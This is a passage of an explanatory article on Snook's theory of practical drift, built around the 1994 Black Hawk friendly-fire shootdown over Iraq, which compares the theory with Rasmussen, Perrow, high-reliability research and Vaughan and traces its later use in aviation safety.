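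Other gaps had been there from the start. Stars and Stripes (1994), reporting on the Accident Board's findings, wrote that the Army's helicopters typically had a high degree of independence and that no one agency coordinated their movements with other aircraft. Following the rules more closely would not have fixed this, because nobody had been assigned to do the coordinating.

### How much drift explains

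Taken strictly, drift only partly explains how the operation's written rules and actual practice came to differ. It accounts for part of the missed handoff and possibly for the missed meetings. It accounts for the failure to report only if the Board's legal adviser was right about common practice. It does not explain why the lead pilot was certain he was looking at Hinds or why the IFF replies were missing.

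Snook's point about what units expect of one another explains more. The Airborne Command Element expected the F-15 pilots to ask him for guidance about a possible enemy, as the rules required. The F-15 pilots expected to be first into the zone, as the rules also required, but the helicopters were already there because of an approved exception rather than drift. People in one unit relied on a rule that did not describe what another unit was doing, and how the mismatch arose made little difference to the outcome.

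The remedy depends on whether a gap comes from drift or from a missing rule. Snook's warning against stricter rules is sensible where a rule demands more than the work needs. But the Black Hawks had too few rules written for them. The task force needed a procedure for handing helicopters over, and it needed to tell the fighter pilots and AWACS crews about the exception to the sweep. A manager who assumed every gap was drift might hesitate to write the missing instructions.

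Research had done little to help managers tell these cases apart. Bisbey wrote in 2014 that direct empirical research on practical drift was lacking, and that knowledge of it came from looking back at accidents. This is a serious limitation because an accident investigation finds the gap between rule and practice at the end of the process. Showing drift requires comparing practice at several dates, preferably before anyone knows whether an accident will follow.

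### Rasmussen's boundary

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described a similar process in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, three years before Snook's book. He pictured work as moving within limits set by cost, workload and safety. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs, and both pressures tend to move the work toward the safety limit. When a system has several layers of defense, a breach of one may have no visible effect, so people can get close to the limit without noticing. Whether one person's shortcut is safe then depends partly on what others have done to the remaining defenses.

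This is close to Snook's account of units that adapt separately and then suddenly depend on one another, but the emphasis differs. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* contrasts Rasmussen's image of a boundary with Snook's image of a gap between what people say they do and what they actually do. Rasmussen explains why practice moves in a dangerous direction, while Snook concentrates on how it separates from the rules. Snook's cycle also includes the point at which units suddenly become tightly coupled, and the stricter rules that follow a disaster.

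Leveson and colleagues apply Rasmussen's idea to the AWACS handoff, which they describe as "migration toward the boundaries of safe behavior". *Engineering a Safer World* openly builds on Rasmussen's work. Some of the background also fits his account better than Snook's. Defense budgets were shrinking while the armed forces took on more operations. Leveson and colleagues say that the military, including AWACS crews, was working at a faster pace than ever, with poor morale, inadequate training and high turnover. Those conditions push people to save effort even where the rules are reasonable.

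Work near a limit should also produce close calls, and this operation had them. An officer who served as Airborne Command Element told GAO about near midair collisions, unsafe refueling and unsafe takeoffs. He dated the safety meeting on flight discipline to late February or early March 1994, several weeks earlier than Leveson and colleagues do. Together with the Black Hawk pilots' complaint about radar locks, these incidents make it hard to see the period before the shootdown as uneventful, but they do not show that the helicopter handoff was becoming more dangerous.

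In his 2025 message to safety engineers, Ladkin accuses Snook of making central use of Rasmussen's "Migration to the Boundary" "without crediting Rasmussen". Ladkin summarizes Rasmussen's idea as people changing their tasks to make them easier, or sometimes to make them possible at all, so that they no longer work as the organization intended. This description matches Snook's second and third phases.

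Ladkin quotes no passage from Snook's book and says nothing specific about its reference list, so his message does not establish the charge. If the list omits Rasmussen, Snook failed to acknowledge an important predecessor, but the omission alone would not show that Snook took the idea from him. Two people could easily notice independently that workers take shortcuts. Rasmussen did publish first, and his paper already contained much of what people now credit to practical drift.

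## How does the theory compare with other accounts of accidents, and who has used it?

Rasmussen was only one of Snook's predecessors. Social scientists had argued for more than a decade about whether organizations that do dangerous work can avoid disasters. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that disasters are unavoidable in some systems. Researchers based at Berkeley responded with studies of organizations that seemed to avoid them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how people at NASA came to accept a fatal danger over several years. Snook's publisher called the shootdown "a normal accident in a highly reliable organization", combining Perrow's term with the Berkeley group's.

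### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (Roberto, 2007) sets out its two dimensions, interactive complexity and coupling. Interactive complexity is how far parts of a system affect one another in ways that its operators do not expect and often cannot see. A broken machine on an assembly line holds up the next station and everyone can see why, but one failed component in a nuclear plant can upset several subsystems at once, and the operators struggle to interpret the symptoms. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when its processes cannot wait, its steps must follow a fixed order, one method dominates and there is little slack.

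In a system with both properties, small failures can combine in ways nobody planned for, and the effects spread before the operators understand them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are common. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds another part that can interact with the rest. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off inside the reactor and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

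Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of complexity against coupling. Snook could not find a single place on it for the task force because, based on what Perrow had written about military operations and aviation, it belonged in both a loosely coupled quadrant and a tightly coupled one. Snook therefore let coupling vary with the situation, an idea Roberto traces to earlier work by Weick, and the four-part cycle grew out of this change to Perrow's theory.

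Engineers have criticized the chart more broadly. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that it puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, and manufacturing among the least. Yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. They attribute this mismatch to Perrow's classifying industries instead of designs. Engineers can usually choose how tightly to couple what they build. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors, kept aircraft well apart and strictly controlled handoffs between controllers.

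On paper, the division of work between the two AWACS controllers followed the same principle, but the habit of not handing helicopters over undid that division. This supports Snook's change to the theory, which is that a system's coupling can depend on everyday shortcuts as well as on its design.

The shootdown fits Perrow's theory poorly in one respect, because much of the tight coupling in those eight minutes came from the pilots' own haste. The operators of a nuclear plant cannot pause the reactor while they think, but the F-15 pilots could have flown a second pass.

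### High-reliability organizations

Weick later wrote that Perrow's thesis "encouraged counterpoint" (quoted in *Organizing for Reliability*). Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues went to see how people worked in places where Perrow's theory seemed to predict disaster, including two aircraft carriers and US air traffic control. In *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, Bourrier credits them with renewing the study of high-risk organizations by observing normal operations.

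These researchers found expert staff, stable technology, a high priority on safety and close attention to small problems. Several people checked the same important task. On a carrier, at least three helped set the gear that stops a landing aircraft. In a crisis, whoever was closest to the problem made the decisions, and even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. The researchers tended to see bureaucratic rules as an obstacle to expert knowledge. In their view, front-line workers might have to get around a foolish rule to keep everyone safe.

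Snook argues that two of these strengths can also be weaknesses. The experienced staff aboard the AWACS were an additional layer of checking, but he says they also helped to diffuse responsibility. He agrees that front-line workers often improve on a rule, but adds that the improvement may endanger people in another unit who still rely on the original rule.

Leveson and colleagues make a related objection to the Berkeley group's trust in front-line judgment. Breaking a rule can prevent an accident or cause one, and people can usually tell which only in hindsight. They also note that junior sailors on a carrier may call off a landing but may not decide that one should go ahead. Calling off a landing is almost always safe, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. The task force had a comparable safeguard in the Airborne Command Element, who could call off an attack.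 On 14 April the pilots made a local decision to attack, and its safety depended on information they did not have.

The Berkeley findings may also not apply far beyond the organizations studied. The researchers chose organizations with good safety records, but finding certain practices there does not prove that those practices caused the records. Leveson and colleagues add that these organizations had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and a carrier in peacetime could easily delay flights in bad weather. The task force, by contrast, had rotating crews and incompatible radios.

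### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on a cold morning in January 1986 after O-rings, the seals in the joints of its booster rockets, failed. Engineers had argued for a delay in a teleconference the night before. Many scholars blamed that teleconference and attributed the decision to launch to groupthink, the pressure to agree within a close-knit group. Vaughan rejected this explanation in a 1996 book. Thirty-four people took part in the teleconference, and some did not know one another.

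Vaughan looked instead at the earlier launches. Engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings at all. When they found slight erosion after a successful flight, they treated it as an anomaly. When it happened again, they reasoned that the second O-ring in each joint gave enough protection, and they gradually came to regard erosion as normal. As the damage grew, they accepted more of it. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators working with her found a similar pattern in NASA's response to foam that kept breaking off the fuel tank during launch.

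Vaughan and Snook both describe a gradual change in which each step seems reasonable, but they differ in what the people involved can see. NASA's engineers saw the damage to the O-rings, discussed it and together revised their idea of an acceptable risk. In Snook's theory, each unit changes its own routine and cannot see what the others have changed, so nobody receives a warning until the units interact. An outsider might have noticed the trend at NASA by reviewing its flight records, but to find practical drift, someone would have to compare what several units actually did with what each expected of the others.

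Vaughan also had better evidence of change over time. She could follow the O-ring problem from one launch to the next, while most of what Snook could learn about the task force came from investigations into the events of a single morning.

Some of the evidence from Iraq fits Vaughan's theory better than Snook's. The radar locks that Black Hawk pilots complained about in October 1993 were a visible danger, since a lock is a step toward firing a missile. But there is no record of officers examining the problem and concluding that it was tolerable, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings, so they may have just neglected it.

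### A reliable organization?

The claim that the task force was highly reliable rests on its record of over 50,000 flying hours without a major accident. Roberts had proposed counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and classing it as a high-reliability organization if the count was in the tens of thousands. The task force meets this standard if each flying hour counts as one opportunity to fail.

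Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organization would qualify as highly reliable. A dangerous activity could conceivably go wrong at any second, so even an organization with daily accidents might qualify. They would compare accident rates for the same activity over the same length of time. By that standard, they say, even landing on aircraft carriers, a favorite example of high reliability, has a relatively high accident rate.

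Three years is also too short to establish much. An operation that averages one major accident every three years has about a 37% chance of going three years without one, if accidents happen independently. At one a year, the chance is about 5%. Also, the hours fighters flew with no helicopter nearby didn't test whether the task force could keep the two safely apart.

The Berkeley researchers also described how reliable organizations behave, and that description makes a stronger case against Snook's label. Weick and his coauthors listed a preoccupation with failure among the hallmarks of such organizations, and the task force showed little of it. Close calls had led to a safety meeting on flight discipline, and Leveson and colleagues conclude from them that "serious safety problems existed and were not handled".

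Near misses can support either side of the debate. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected alarming incidents involving US nuclear weapons, which a reader can take as evidence of good luck or of good defenses. One way to decide is to look at what people did after each incident. In the task force, the complaint about radar locks changed nothing, and the meeting did not stop the F-15 pilots from bypassing the Airborne Command Element on 14 April. The task force's long run without a major accident was therefore probably due in good part to luck.

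The other half of Snook's formula, the normal accident, is hard to test. As *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, Perrow's theory allows that a system may still have a normal accident however long it has gone without one. So the task force's good record could not have counted against the theory, and the shootdown supports it only weakly.

### Reliability and safety

Leveson and colleagues make a more basic objection, that both older theories confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Perrow and the Berkeley group tend to assume that accidents begin with a failure, and therefore that making every part more reliable, or adding backups, would make the whole system safer.

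Leveson and colleagues' counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines. Every part worked as designed, but the spacecraft crashed because the designers had overlooked how the legs and the software would interact.

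Parts of the shootdown follow this pattern. The Black Hawk crews reliably used the IFF code they knew, and the en route controller did what controllers usually did with helicopters. Neither action would have looked like a failure to the people doing the work. The F-15 and Black Hawk radios worked but could not communicate with each other. The lead pilot's misidentification, however, was a plain failure at a task he had trained for, and a more reliable performance would have saved 26 lives.

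The objection weakens Snook's formula more than his theory. A "highly reliable organization" may be one that carries out its mission day after day, and the task force did so without solving the problem of fighters and helicopters in the same airspace. Practical drift, however, concerns people who do their own jobs competently but endanger others through the way those jobs fit together, and it does not require anything to break. This is much the same kind of accident that Leveson and colleagues say the older theories overlook.

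### Joining the rival theories

Snook's formula suggested that Perrow and the Berkeley group could both be right. Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia (2009) developed this idea in *Normal Accident Theory versus High Reliability Theory*, arguing that the two theories seem to conflict because they describe different points in time. The Berkeley group studied organizations while they were controlling hazards, and Perrow concentrated on the moment when control is lost. Drift connects the two, as safeguards gradually weaken until a small disturbance can set off an accident.

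This removes the apparent contradiction, but if any safe organization may be drifting unnoticed toward an accident, neither a good safety record nor a disaster can prove the combined theory wrong. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledged that resolving the debate did not make the two theories testable, and they proposed recasting Perrow's theory to address the problem. In the title of his reply, Perrow called for "application, not reconciliation".

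### Reception and use

Snook's doctoral study of the shootdown won the Sage-Louis Pondy Best Dissertation Award from the Academy of Management, the main association of management scholars, according to the bookseller LoveReading's biography, *Scott A Snook*. The book then won the academy's George Terry Award.

John Davis called *Friendly Fire* "lucid and well-argued" in *Air Power History*, and Steven Leonard, in *Military History*, thought research into the incident would be incomplete without it. Both remarks come from extracts that Princeton University Press selected, so any reservations the reviewers had would not appear. The publisher also printed an endorsement from Perrow, who praised the analysis even though Snook had revised Perrow's theory, and one from John Carroll of MIT, who called the book a model of organizational analysis. Carroll later joined Leveson in criticizing the theories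 that Snook had drawn on.

Later writers have often used "drift" more broadly than Snook did. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker centered his 2011 book, *Drift into Failure*, on the word. According to *Disaster Incubation*, he credits a model by Barry Turner, a British sociologist who argued in 1978 that disasters develop over years while people overlook or misread warning signs. Dekker also starts from Turner's idea in a later article, *Drifting into failure*, where he examines how well various theories can track a gradual loss of safety margins.

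One of Dekker's main examples is the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000, which followed the failure of a worn jackscrew in the tail. The interval between lubrications of that part had grown from a few hundred flying hours to about 2,500. The shootdown lacks this kind of dated evidence of drift. But the longer intervals were in the approved maintenance schedule, so the written procedure itself had drifted, and following it exactly did not make the plane any safer.

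The theory's most official use is in civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, explains practical drift in its *Safety Management Manual* and credits Snook. The 2018 edition starts from the performance that designers expect when the technology works, the staff are competent and everyone follows procedure. Actual performance departs from this baseline as people find ways to cope with daily conditions. The manual's causes of drift include changes to the system and interactions with other systems, so its definition would cover the incompatible radios and the abolished liaison post, which fit Snook's own definition poorly. The manual recommends audits, observation and safety indicators to catch drift early. Airlines that follow this advice could collect the repeated measurements that the theory needs, but the manual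 does not test Snook's mechanism.

Writing on workplace safety sometimes leaves out the most distinctive part of Snook's theory, the mistaken expectations that units have of one another. In *Catch the invisible drift*, Leemann treats drift as a problem of compliance, warning that employees will go back to improvising when managers are not watching.

Others have applied the book to new accidents quickly. In December 2024 a US Navy cruiser in the Red Sea shot down an American F/A-18 by mistake, and both aviators ejected. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) appeared three days later. It asks whether the urgency of defending the carrier had led the crew to relax its usual checks, and argues that accountability lies in fixing weaknesses in the system. Nobody outside the Navy could have known yet how the crew normally worked, so the comparison with the Black Hawks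 raised questions to investigate but was not evidence of drift.

Researchers have also drawn on the older debate to study artificial intelligence. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines normal accident theory and high-reliability research with ideas from AI safety to help people judge the risks of particular AI applications. Its framework focuses on a system's properties and does not measure how working practice changes over time.
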